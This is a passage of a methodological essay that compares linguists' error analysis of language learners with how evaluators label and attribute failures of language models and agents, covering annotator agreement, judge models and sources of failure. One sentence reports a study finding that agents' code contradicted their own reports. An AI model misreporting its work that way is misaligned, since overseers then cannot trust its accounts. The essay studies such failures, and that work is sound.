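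The judge compared these answers with the 89% and concluded that the models had noticed the puppies and then mishandled them. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts as Collapse, while the first reviewers gave that label to 4 and the second reviewers to 8. One of the second reviewers, who didn't know about the defect, wrote that the model had "treated them as 0 spotted because spots were not mentioned".

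Beesetty had already looked for translation errors by comparing the numbers in each version of a problem. This revealed that a Chinese problem about eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes had turned into one where every apartment was vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. It couldn't reveal the missing spots, because the number 13 was still there.

The faulty problem explains much of why the judge used the label more often, but not why it disagreed with the reviewers about individual transcripts. With that group of problems removed, kappa was still only 0.180.

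### The study's limits and its four checks

The 2,316 records come from only eight basic school mathematics problems, with different numbers and languages. Beesetty tested one category and one main judge. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a difference between languages could reflect either a strict reviewer or a real difference in how models failed. Beesetty was the first-round reviewer for Telugu. The sample over-represents transcripts that the judge had flagged, so its percentages don't apply to the whole set.

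Two judges can disagree about which transcripts belong in a category but put about the same number in it, so a low kappa doesn't prove that the overall percentages are wrong. The disagreement still matters a great deal to a developer who plans to read the failures in one category and fix whatever caused them.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. If a program tests the categories in order, run it again with the order reversed. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
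2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample from six languages gave a kappa of 0.280 and almost equal rates of Collapse (62% for the judge and 59% for the reviewers), because the first reviews to arrive were in the languages that models handled best.
4. If one judge uses a category much more often than another, read the cases responsible before reporting the difference.

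The first two take almost no work because they reuse the existing labels. The third takes the most work, and it is worth having two people label the same sample. With only one set of reviewers, Beesetty would have concluded that the category itself was unusable.

### Agreement reached by discussion

Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for their taxonomy, MAST, after the three rounds of labelling and discussion, which covered 15 transcripts.

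Such rounds work well for improving definitions but are a poor test of them, because by the end the definitions have been adjusted to suit the transcripts under discussion and the annotators have learned how their colleagues interpret them. A judge model, or a person new to the taxonomy, has only the written definitions. Fifteen transcripts are also too few to test the rarer categories. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of appearing in none of them.

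Agreement was 0.79 on systems that Cemri and colleagues hadn't used to build the taxonomy, which is the better guide to how well MAST works elsewhere. Their judge model had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts and an accuracy of 94%. If both figures describe the same decisions, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, mostly because any one transcript contains few of the 14 failure modes. The 94% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though a kappa of 0.77 is still good.

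In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified which agent caused each failure and at which step. When they worked separately, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. After discussion, they agreed on every label. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but only the scores from before it indicate how much another group of annotators would be likely to agree.

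In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used four broad categories derived from MAST. They practised together, then separately chose one main category for each failed run. Their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. This isn't directly comparable with MAST's 0.88, because choosing the main category is harder than marking every category that applies. But many published percentages are based on choosing a main category.

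### Which labels people agree on

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two copies of a model half of a puzzle's information and let them try to solve it by exchanging messages. A judge model answered four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Four experts then answered the same questions for 100 conversations, without knowing the judge's answers or whether the pair had succeeded.

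| Question | Agreement among experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Judge and expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Did every claim have a source? | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| Did either agent ask for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Did they combine their information before deciding? | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer? | 0.567 | 0.508 |

The experts agreed least about whether every claim had a source. They had to check every value in a long conversation, and some were evidently stricter than others. The judge agreed with the experts' majority vote on this question much more than the experts agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues suggest that a majority vote evens out individual differences in strictness, which is plausible. However, this means a judge can score well against the majority even on a question that experts answer inconsistently.

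They describe the experts' agreement as "moderate to substantial", using a common scale where moderate starts at 0.40 and substantial at 0.60. The lowest value counts as moderate only after rounding. These labels are conventions, and giving the number for each category is more useful because an average of 0.58 would hide the category with the lowest agreement.

As in Beesetty's study, a failure often had several labels. In 67% of the failed conversations, the judge answered no to at least two of the four questions. In another 13% it answered yes to all four, so these failures must have some other explanation.

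People seem to agree more about what happened than about how an agent went wrong. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by agents, three graduate students labelled 50 runs. They matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on both the source of the risk and the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. The best model scored 16.5% on that last question. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing scientific research, likewise reports that it was easier to agree that an agent's code contradicted its report than to agree on failures that involve judging the agent's thinking. It treats its results for the second kind as less certain.

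Sometimes annotators disagree because more than one label is reasonable. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops when it finds that necessary software is missing. One annotator might record an incomplete procedure, another a failure of resources, and a third a departure from the method. Better definitions could lead all three to choose the same label, but would not add any information about the cause to the transcript.

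### Broad and detailed categories

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several models discuss a question before answering. Three annotators labelled 200 failed debates, giving each debate every category that applied. To measure agreement, the researchers divided the number of labels the annotators shared by the number that any of them had used. The result was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones.

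These figures aren't corrected for chance, and some categories are extremely common. The most common, failing to recover from an error or disagreement, applies to 94.9% of the failed debates in the study. An annotator who applied it to every failed debate without reading any would nearly always be right.

When models had to label a whole debate at once, they struggled more with the detailed categories than with the broad ones. They could sometimes identify a broad problem, such as a poor decision by the group, but often couldn't tell which message had caused it or whether a later one had corrected it. Pitre and colleagues got much better results from a procedure that first collected evidence from each debate and then matched it to categories. Against the final human labels, it scored an F1 of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. F1 penalizes both missed and unnecessary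 labels and has a maximum of 1.

A single judge model may also label the same debates inconsistently. For one category, agreeing on an answer too soon, the researchers had a model label the same debates twice using almost identical definitions. The labels matched in 81% of debates (kappa 0.62). If nearly one label in five changes, a difference of a few percentage points between two systems probably isn't worth explaining.

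Linguists have had similar results with learners' errors. In *LEARN* (Gajo, Polizzi and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled errors in conversations between Italian students and English-speaking chatbots, using 59 categories adapted from the Louvain group's manual. On five texts that both labelled, their agreement was 0.77 on gamma, a measure that also accounts for whether they marked the same words. That is high for so many categories, though five texts is a small sample.

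Gajo and colleagues also calculated agreement without the tags they considered among the most subjective, which cover spelling and features of online writing such as missing capital letters. Removing them should have raised the score if they had been lowering it, but the score fell slightly, to 0.75. The drop is too small to mean much, but it gives no reason to think these tags are harder to agree on than the rest.

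They then trained two of Meta's Llama 3 models to add the tags automatically. The larger one scored 0.472 (on F1 again) with the detailed tags and 0.502 with nine broad categories. The second score averages very different results, including 0.85 for features of online writing, 0.33 for grammar and 0.20 for vocabulary. An analyst who saw only the average could easily overestimate how well the models recognised grammatical errors, because more than a third of all the tags were for capital letters. Neither model correctly predicted the tag for awkward style, although the data contained 54 examples of it, about as many as for missing words. Today's leading models are far more capable and would probably do better.

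### Why agreement doesn't make a label true

Agreement shows that judges can apply a label consistently, but it can't show that the label is correct, because the judges may share a wrong assumption. For example, two teachers who learned from the same textbook might both attribute "Does John can sing?" to the influence of French. If they did the same with every similar sentence, their kappa would be 1, even if the learners had actually overextended an English rule.

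Annotators can also share information that biases them. If the reviewers of the puppy problem had worked from the English original, they would probably have agreed with the judge that the models had overlooked the spots.

Knowing that a run failed may have a similar effect. Pitre and colleagues report that agents agreed on an answer too soon in 71% of failed debates and only 20% of successful ones. But the model that labelled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the model that labelled the successful ones wasn't told the outcome. In another part of the study, they paired right and wrong debates on the same questions, 304 in all, and hid the outcome from the judge. The judge found premature agreement about equally often in both groups. The two comparisons used different debates and slightly different definitions, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. But quick agreement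 on a wrong answer looks like a mistake to anyone who knows the answer is wrong, and annotators who all know this will tend to agree with each other. Evaluators can reduce this bias by mixing successful runs with failed ones and not telling annotators which are which.

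## Assigning an error to a source

An analyst who attributes an error to one source needs evidence that would look different if the error had come from another. Linguists spent much of the 1970s arguing about what that evidence could be. Evaluators of language models have the same problem, with more possible sources to consider.

### The linguists' sources

Selinker's 1972 paper named five processes that shape a learner's interlanguage:

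- *Language transfer* is the influence of the first language.
- *Transfer of training* is the influence of teaching. Selinker's example was Serbo-Croatian speakers who said *he* for women as well as men. Their own language makes the distinction, but their textbooks had drilled *he* and hardly ever *she*.
- *Strategies of second-language learning* are ways of making the language easier to learn, such as reducing it to fewer rules.
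- *Strategies of communication* are ways of getting a message across with limited means, such as leaving out endings that the listener doesn't need.
- *Overgeneralisation* is the extension of a rule to cases it doesn't cover.

Jack Richards concentrated on intralingual errors and in 1971 divided them into four types. In overgeneralisation, the learner blends two patterns, as in "He can sings". In ignorance of rule restrictions, the learner uses a pattern where English doesn't allow it, as in "I made him to do it". In incomplete application of rules, the learner stops partway, as in the question "You like to sing?" In false concepts, the learner misunderstands what a form means. For example, a learner who takes *was* for a general sign of the past might write "One day it was happened".

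The four types overlap a good deal. Frith quotes "She did not found it" and explains it as a false analogy with "She found it", which makes it an overgeneralisation. But the learner has also ignored a restriction, since *did* needs the basic form of the verb, and has applied only half of the rule for negatives, adding *did* without changing *found* to *find*. These labels mostly redescribe the sentence. "Ignorance of rule restrictions" means that the learner broke a restriction and didn't know about it, but we can't tell from the sentence whether they knew.

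Selinker's processes differ more from one another, but one sentence can still fit several of them. Another of Frith's examples is "I am not liking it", which Frith explains by the learner's belief that *-ing* can go on any verb. That would be overgeneralisation. If the learner speaks Hindi, transfer is just as likely, because Hindi forms its ordinary present tense from a participle and a form of "be". If the first month of the course was on sentences like "I am reading", the source could be the teaching. A learner who uses one present tense for everything is simplifying English, which is one of Selinker's learning strategies.

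More than one of these could be true at once. A Hindi speaker might overextend *-ing* more readily because the result resembles Hindi. Frith notes that errors often have multiple sources, which makes it very difficult to assign them to specific ones. If the recording form has room for only one source, any entry for such an error will be false.

### How many errors come from the first language?

Dulay and Burt tried to determine the importance of transfer by counting errors. In work published in 1974, they classified 513 errors from the natural speech of 179 children aged five to eight who were learning English. They attributed only 4.7% to the child's first language and 87.1% to the same developmental strategies that children use when learning a first language. The rest fitted neither group. They suggested that children might learn better with less explicit teaching of grammar.

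Other researchers got very different figures. Rod Ellis compared several of their studies in *The Study of Second Language Acquisition* (1994), and the share of errors attributed to the first language ranged from 3%, in an earlier study by Dulay and Burt, to 51%. Mukattash found 23% among Arabic speakers, and Lott found about half among Italian students.

Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between learners. Many of the higher figures come from adults, who may rely more on their first language than young children do. Proficiency matters too. Frith describes a 1974 study by Taylor in which adult beginners used transfer more than intermediate students did. That makes sense because a beginner doesn't yet know enough English to overextend its rules.

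But the analysts also used different rules for ambiguous errors. Dulay and Burt kept only errors that they could classify "without question" as interference or developmental. A Spanish-speaking child might say "I no want it", for example. An analyst could call this transfer, because Spanish puts *no* before the verb, or developmental, because young children learning English as their first language also say things like this. The analyst could also exclude the sentence.

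The way an analyst codes ambiguous errors can greatly change the result. Dulay and Burt's 4.7% is about 24 errors. Suppose they had set aside another 220 as ambiguous. An analyst who included those and attributed all of them to the first language would report 244 errors out of 733, or 33%, while one who included them but attributed none to the first language would report 3%. One coding rule could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between Dulay and Burt's results and the middle of Ellis's range, even if the learners did not differ.

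Dropping ambiguous cases can also bias the results. Where two languages differ on a point that native-speaking children also get wrong, most transfer errors will look developmental as well, so dropping them removes many of the errors that transfer may have caused. An analyst can avoid this by reporting how many errors clearly fit transfer, how many clearly don't, and how many could be either. Readers can then see the lowest and highest possible share of errors due to transfer.

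Studies that reported a lot of transfer also had problems. Scott and Tucker (1974) studied 22 Arabic speakers in Beirut and concluded that interference persistently caused trouble with prepositions and articles. Frith objects that they did not try to work out how much of the trouble came from Arabic and how much from the complicated meanings of English articles and prepositions, which are hard for nearly everyone.

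### Comparing speakers of different languages

In setting out their reservations about error analysis in 1977, Schachter and Celce-Murcia urged great caution in naming the cause of any type of error, because so many errors have more than one possible explanation. For example, a Chinese speaker may write "There are many people live near the lake". The learner may have trouble with English relative clauses and have left out *who*, or may be following a common Chinese pattern of introducing a topic and then commenting on it.

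An analyst who can't find the source of a single error can often find it by comparing groups of learners. If Hindi speakers say "I am not liking it" much more often than French speakers at the same level with the same teaching, the difference is good evidence of transfer from Hindi, since French has no similar present tense. If both groups say it equally often, Hindi isn't needed to explain the error. Scott Jarvis later set out three things to look for: speakers of one language should behave alike, they should differ from speakers of other languages, and their English should match how they use their own language. A difference in rates between groups still doesn't show why a particular student made the error.

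Much recent work on transfer relies on annotators' judgment instead. *RILEC* (2026) is a collection of sentences showing the influence of Russian on learners' English, some from real essays and some generated by computer. It has five categories:

| Category | Learner's words | Proposed influence of Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an expression | for every of us | Word-for-word translation |
| Synonyms | The distance can be overcame by the train | One Russian verb means both *cover* and *overcome* |
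| Tense | In 1999 the share decreases | Russian allows the present tense here |
| Transliteration | money comes to the cassa | Russian *kassa*, a cash desk |
| Word form | $5 billions | Russian uses a plural |

The evidence is much stronger for some categories than for others. *Cassa* has no obvious source other than Russian. But "$5 billions" could just as well come from overextending the English plural, by analogy with "five dollars". The paper also counts *will* after *if*, as in "if we will have enough time", as a tense error caused by Russian, which does use the future there. Yet according to its introduction, Spanish speakers are prone to the same error, and Spanish, like English, normally uses the present tense after *if*. Spanish speakers presumably reason that a future event needs *will*, and Russian speakers may be doing the same.

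Four linguists labelled 500 of the sentences separately, and each pair agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.84). But earlier annotators had already marked all 500 as interference, so the linguists showed only that they could sort Russian influence into types, which is easier than telling it apart from other sources of error.

In *Tracing L1 Interference in English Learner Writing Using a Longitudinal Corpus*, Acharya, Liebl and colleagues (2025) used both judgment and comparison. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark errors in students' essays and explain any that came from the first language. Native speakers of Arabic and Mandarin then checked ten explanations each and found all 20 plausible. In one explanation, the model attributed the spelling "attande", for *attend*, to sounds missing from Arabic. An ordinary spelling error is also plausible, but the checkers only had to decide whether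 transfer was a reasonable explanation, not whether it was the best one.

When Acharya and colleagues compared the sentence structures used by Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese speakers, they found no strong pattern specific to any group. Compound nouns were more prominent in the Vietnamese speakers' essays than in the Chinese speakers', although Chinese uses compounds heavily. The lack of a strong pattern doesn't refute the 20 explanations, because the comparison covered structures in all the writing, not just the errors. It also included only 57 writers, four of them Vietnamese, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

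A program can make larger comparisons. Berti, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning*, trained one to guess a writer's first language from their English. It measures the relative frequency of each word or grammatical feature in a text and learns how much weight to give each frequency. Researchers can then see which features have the largest weights. Because the program counts correct forms as well as errors, it can also detect constructions that writers with a particular first language overuse or avoid.

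The program learns a statistical correlation, as Berti and colleagues point out. Italian speakers may share a turn of phrase because of Italian, or because many of them used similar textbooks at school. Comparing Italian speakers who learned English in Italy with others who learned it elsewhere would help distinguish these explanations. If the phrase is common only in the first group, teaching is the more likely source.

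### Possible sources of a model's failure

A language model has no first language unless researchers train it on one language and then another. But its failures can come from at least eight sources, half of them outside the model.

| Source | How it could produce a failure | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A fact is missing, rare or wrong in the text the model learned from | Supply the fact and ask again |
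| Tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model reads | The model doesn't see the separate letters of a word | Put spaces between the letters |
| Training objective | Learning to predict likely text favours a plausible guess | Train otherwise identical models with different objectives |
| Later tuning | Training on human approval rewards agreeing with the user | Test the model from before the tuning |
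| Prompt | Two instructions conflict | Remove one of them |
| Surrounding software | A program cuts off the end of a long document | Inspect exactly what the model received |
| Test item | The question leaves out a necessary fact | Have an expert solve it without the answer key |
| Grader | The program rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format | Grade the answers by hand |

Checking the prompt, the software, the test item and the grader takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that first. Usually only the developer can check the training objective or the later tuning. When outside evaluators name one of these as the source, they are nearly always reasoning from what seems likely, like a linguist who hears "Does John can sing?" and guesses that the error comes from French.

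A check can also succeed without identifying the source of the error. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty but gets it right when the prompt includes the year. The training data may never have contained the year, or the model may have learned it but failed to recall it for this wording of the question. Supplying the year would fix the error in either case.

### Missing knowledge or failure to apply it

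Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, tried to separate two common explanations for a wrong answer, that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that it has the knowledge but misapplies it. They gave three Korean models 7,340 multiple-choice questions, mostly from official exams, and collected 5,808 wrong answers. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared the reasoning behind each wrong answer with a worked solution and chose from 13 types of failure.

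| Group | Wrong answers | Share | Largest type in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,422 | 58.9% | Recalls a fact or value incorrectly (2,425) |
| Application | 1,736 | 29.9% | States the correct rule but misjudges its scope, condition or exception (1,401) |
| Other | 650 | 11.2% | Defective question (342) |

The judge could only go by what the models wrote. One question asks how someone with a lot of savings can protect all of it. The answer is to divide the money among several banks, because deposit insurance has a limit for each one. A model whose reasoning never mentions the limit may not know about it, or may know but not have thought of it. The scheme counts both as knowledge failures, under a type for reasoning that never engages the required knowledge (395 answers).

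The largest type of application error is even harder to assign. A model that states a rule correctly but overlooks an exception may not know the exception, which would make the error one of knowledge. This type makes up 81% of the application group. Moving all of it to the knowledge group would raise the knowledge share from 59% to 83% and cut the application share from 30% to 6%. That would go too far, since some of these models did know the exception and misjudged the case. But the split between knowledge and application depends heavily on how the scheme classifies overlooked exceptions.

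The worked solutions also add some uncertainty, because GPT-5.4 wrote them itself after seeing the correct answers and no expert verified them. Two people checked the judge's labels for how much application each of 60 questions requires and agreed with it reasonably well (kappa 0.69), but this check did not cover the diagnoses of the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues also tested the diagnoses directly, which few studies of this kind do. They gave two of the models the knowledge required for 702 questions and asked the questions again. If the diagnoses were right, this should correct most of the knowledge failures and few of the application failures.

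| Original diagnosis | K-EXAONE corrected | Solar Open corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact incorrectly | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Stated the correct rule but misjudged its scope | 75.9% | 78.9% |

Supplying knowledge corrected more than three-quarters of the failures in which the model supposedly had the knowledge already. The correction rate was higher for failures attributed to missing knowledge, as expected, but for Solar Open the difference was only about six percentage points. One explanation is that the model lacked the knowledge in many of the cases where it supposedly had it. Another is that a reminder helps a model apply a rule it already knows. To tell these apart, the researchers would need to try supplying something else, such as a hint to check for exceptions without saying what they are. They would also need to ask the questions again with nothing added, because some wrong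 answers would change by chance.

The high figures for recalled facts are also less impressive than they look. Most of the benchmark questions ask for a fact, such as the number of judges on Korea's Constitutional Court, so supplying the fact means supplying the answer.

Kim and colleagues treat these results as supporting evidence, not as a definitive explanation of individual errors. For their main experiment, which is better designed, they wrote 287 new questions that rely on the same knowledge as existing ones but make it harder to apply. The easier new questions involve one rule, and the model must work out whether the case meets its conditions. In the harder ones, two or more rules compete, and the model must decide which one governs. Eight models answered each question with and without three relevant facts.

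With the facts, seven of the eight models got between 83% and 100% of the easier questions right. On the harder questions, all eight scored between 63% and 94%. Errors that remain after a model has received the facts are much better evidence that it has trouble applying them than a label based on its reasoning. They aren't conclusive, because some questions may have needed a fact that the model didn't receive. The researchers drew the three facts from a longer list, typically of about eight, and wrote them without reference to the new questions.

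The results also depend on the model. On a smaller set of questions matched for knowledge, and without the extra facts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93% on the easier questions and 82% on the harder ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93% on both.

### When a fix can confirm the cause

Software faults are easier to trace. If a program crashes after a library update, a user can reinstall the old version. If the crash stops, and comes back when the user reinstalls the new one, the update almost certainly caused it. Nobody can remove a document from a trained model this way, and retraining a large model without that document is far too expensive to do for each wrong answer.

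Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied 705 failures that people reported when running or adapting DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own computers. They built one taxonomy for symptoms, with 33 detailed categories, and a separate one for root causes, with 27. Two annotators labelled each report on both, so the researchers could count how often each cause produced each symptom. The four causes that most often led to wrong output were:

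| Root cause | Crash | Wrong output | Hang or slow running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software versions or systems | 149 | 67 | 13 | 229 |
| Incorrect settings | 72 | 63 | 6 | 141 |
| Tokenizer and text processing | 10 | 41 | 0 | 51 |
| Quantization and numerical problems | 31 | 35 | 0 | 66 |
| All other causes, including unknown | 169 | 33 | 16 | 218 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 35 | 705 |

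A single list that mixed causes with symptoms would have hidden these relationships. The table can still be misread, because a symptom that one cause usually produces may more often come from other causes. Yu and colleagues call wrong output a distinctive signature of tokenizer defects, and 80% of those defects (41 of 51) produced it. But tokenizer defects caused only 17% of the wrong outputs (41 of 239), so blaming the tokenizer for a wrong output would be a mistake about five times in six. Incompatible software and incorrect settings were both more common causes.

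In one reported case, an updated tokenizer no longer worked with the program running the model. As a result, the model failed to enter its reasoning mode and so approached problems the wrong way. An evaluator with only the transcript would probably have recorded a reasoning failure.

A fix can confirm this sort of cause, but Yu and colleagues didn't require one. They identified causes from the reports, error logs and discussions with the software's maintainers. Agreement between the two annotators was very high (kappa above 0.92), but both had read the same maintainers' diagnoses. The annotators put 20 reports in the taxonomy's "unknown" category. The percentages are based on public reports from people who install models themselves, so they are weak evidence about failures in a commercial chatbot.

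### Agent failures inside and outside the agent

An agent's run can fail because of the model's decisions or because of the software it uses. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give the example of a failed tool call. They call the failure *agentic* if the agent invented an invalid argument, *non-agentic* if the request was valid but the outside service was unavailable, and *mixed* if the service returned a garbled response that the agent then failed to check. A log might show much the same failed call in all three cases.

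They applied this scheme to 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Annotators recorded each failure's source, its type, the stage of work at which it arose and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. A second annotator then labelled a sample without seeing the original labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was good but not excellent:

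| Sample | Source | Stage | Ability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 failures from GitHub | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 failures from papers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

In an early pilot, agreement had been only 0.3 to 0.4, so Li and colleagues tightened their definitions. People agreed at least as well on the source as on anything else, perhaps because there are only three sources to choose from, compared with 65 types, and developers' reports often include a diagnosis.

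The source and type labels aren't fully independent either, because the list of types is divided into agentic, non-agentic and mixed branches. Choosing "Tool Misuse" implies an agentic source, and choosing "External API/Tool Failure" implies a non-agentic one. To separate the two labels, the list would need a neutral type such as "failed tool call", which an annotator could combine with any source.

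Of the GitHub failures, 51.7% were agentic, 47.5% non-agentic and only 0.8% mixed. The last figure seems very low for systems in which agents and software constantly interact. If a service goes down and the agent repeats the same request until it runs out of time, both the outage and the repetition contributed, and fixing either might have prevented the failure. The annotators had to choose the main source, and that choice depends partly on what they think an agent ought to handle. The mixed label also covers failures whose main source is unclear from the evidence, so it doesn't distinguish them from failures where both sources contributed.

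The shares also depend on where the failures came from, as the estimates of transfer probably did. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%. Developers report what breaks in their software, and researchers write about what interests them. Li and colleagues say that neither set measures how common these failures are in practice.

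They also looked for fixes to 50 of the failures and found them for 17. Developers had fixed all ten non-agentic failures in this group outside the agent. Of the seven agentic ones, they had fixed four in the agent and three by changing settings, the surrounding framework or documentation. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the labels aren't independent of the fixes because the annotators could use descriptions of fixes when choosing labels. A developer may also fix an error somewhere other than its source. If an agent keeps sending dates in the wrong format, the quickest solution may be to make the tool accept that format.

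An analyst can make source labels more useful by recording the evidence beside each one. "Service unavailable; the provider reported an outage at that time" is a much stronger entry than "service unavailable; stated in the agent's output". If the only evidence is that an explanation seems plausible, the analyst should note that and name at least one other source that would fit. Someone can then test the explanations against each other, for instance by changing one thing in the failed run and rerunning it.

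## Inferring the system that produces the errors

Error analysis was meant to work out the rules a learner is following, which goes further than listing a well-supported source for every error. Those rules have to produce the learner's correct sentences as well as the errors.

### From a list of errors to a set of rules

A learner who asks "Does John can sing?" could be following either of two rules. The first is that every English question needs a form of *do* before the subject and a basic verb form after it. The second is that *does* works like the French *est-ce que*, a fixed phrase that goes in front of an unchanged statement. Both rules produce this question, so collecting more sentences of the same kind won't show which one the learner is following, but other kinds of questions will.

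| Statement | Question under the first rule | Question under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| John can sing | Does John can sing? | Does John can sing? |
| John sings | Does John sing? | Does John sings? |
| They can sing | Do they can sing? | Does they can sing? |

A learner who says "Does John sing?" and "Do they can sing?" is probably forming questions by putting a form of "do" before the subject. "Does John sing?" is correct English, so an analyst who collected only errors would have thrown away half of this evidence.

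The analyst should write down what each rule predicts before collecting the new sentences, because one can nearly always invent a rule afterwards that fits them. Ko (2010) made a prediction of this kind in *The Role of Presuppositionality in the Second Language Acquisition of English Articles*. Children learning English as their first language sometimes use *the* instead of *a* for one member of a group. After hearing about three ducks, a child might say "the duck swam away" when any one of the three could be meant. Ko reasoned that if this error comes from distinctions of meaning that all languages share, second-language learners should make it too, as long as their first language isn't responsible. An experiment testing this found similar patterns in both groups. That doesn't prove the explanation, since two groups can make the same error for different reasons. But Ko had specified where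 the errors should occur, so the prediction could have failed.

### The comparative fallacy

In *The Comparative Fallacy in Interlanguage Studies* (1983), the linguist Robert Bley-Vroman argued that researchers often miss a learner's rules because they describe the learner's language in terms of the target language, a mistake he called the *comparative fallacy*. The terms "error" and "obligatory occasion" are both defined relative to the target language.

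Suppose a learner uses *the* for any particular person or thing they have in mind, and *a* for everything else. In English, the choice depends mostly on whether the listener can tell which one the speaker means.

| What the learner means | English | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| A car they have already mentioned | the car | the car |
| A friend the listener has never heard of | a friend | the friend |
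| Any pen at all | a pen | a pen |
| The winner of tomorrow's race, whoever that is | the winner | a winner |

The learner is perfectly consistent and needs to learn only to consider what the listener knows. But scored against English, the learner gets each article right half the time, so an analyst would probably conclude that the learner is guessing, and a teacher might respond with more practice on articles in general.

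Year, in *Instances of the Comparative Fallacy*, finds the problem in a study of Chinese speakers by Robertson (2000). Eighteen learners worked in pairs, with one describing a diagram so that the other could draw it. Robertson counted how often they supplied an article where a native speaker would use one, and concluded that they left articles out unsystematically. But Robertson didn't count the articles they used where English doesn't need one. The learners may have been applying a rule, too. English nouns such as *water* and *cats* often take no article, and a learner who extends that pattern too far will leave out articles in a way that looks random. Year admits that these omissions are hard to tell from random ones.

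A 2002 study by Liu and Gleason did count unnecessary uses of *the*, on a 91-item test. They found that the learners' choices depended on the meaning of the noun phrase and changed as their English improved. This suggests that Robertson may have missed a system, but doesn't establish it, because the learners had various first languages and were filling in gaps on paper.

Some learners' forms make little sense until the analyst stops comparing them with English. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Acquisition of English*, Huebner (1983) followed a man who spoke Hmong and Lao and picked up English without lessons. The man used a form that sounded like *is a* to mark the boundary between the topic of a sentence and what he said about it. An analyst working from English would have counted some of these uses as verb errors and others as article errors, and would have missed the form's purpose.

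A high score can hide a learner's rule too. Kim's *The Comparative Fallacy in SLA Literature* discusses an experiment in which 100 Spanish speakers learned which English verbs allow both "give a book to her" and "give her a book". The researchers counted correct answers but didn't examine how the learners sorted the verbs. A learner who decided that short verbs allow both patterns would be right about *give*, *send* and *explain*, but wrong about *say*.

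Linguists disagree about how far to take Bley-Vroman's warning. Song, in *The Comparative Fallacy in SLA Research*, objects even to comparing learners with a class of native speakers who did the same task. Year recommends such comparisons, because native speakers don't always follow the textbook rules either. Year's position seems more sensible. A learner's language can be a system in its own right and still be worth comparing with English, especially if the learner wants to speak English. The damage comes from sorting a learner's sentences into right and wrong and then studying only the wrong ones. An analyst can avoid this by first grouping all the sentences in which the learner used *the* and looking for what they have in common.

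In error analysis of a language model, the reference answers play the role that English plays for someone learning it. Suppose a model compares the digits after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers. It will rank 9.11 above 9.9, which is wrong, and 9.25 above 9.18, which is right. If an evaluator reports "50% on comparing decimals", that score reflects the mix of questions on the test and doesn't identify the rule that produced both the right and the wrong answers.

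### Subtraction bugs

This kind of inference has worked best in arithmetic, because an analyst can program a suspected rule and compare every digit of its answers with the pupil's. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a system that did this for subtraction. They called a precisely defined faulty procedure a *bug*. Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that saying a pupil has a bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be.

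One bug concerns borrowing from a zero. As VanLehn describes it, the pupil changes the zero to a nine but doesn't continue borrowing to the left. For 305 − 128, the pupil works as follows:

1. In the units column, 8 is larger than 5, so the pupil needs to borrow from the tens.
2. The tens digit is 0. The pupil changes it to 9 and turns the 5 into 15, but forgets to reduce the 3 in the hundreds column to 2.
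3. The columns now give 15 − 8 = 7, 9 − 2 = 7 and 3 − 1 = 2.

The pupil writes 277 instead of 177. The same procedure gives the correct answer, 224, for 352 − 128, because there is no zero to borrow from. For 406 − 138 it gives 368, again 100 too high. A pupil who gives all three answers is very unlikely to be making random slips.

Identifying the bug behind a pupil's errors depends heavily on the choice of problems. A pupil who answers 48 to 50 − 18 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, or may believe that zero minus any number is that number. Both bugs also give 44 for 60 − 24, and a page of such problems wouldn't distinguish them. Adding 52 − 18 would distinguish them. The first bug gives 46, while the second gives the right answer, 34, because the problem contains no zero.

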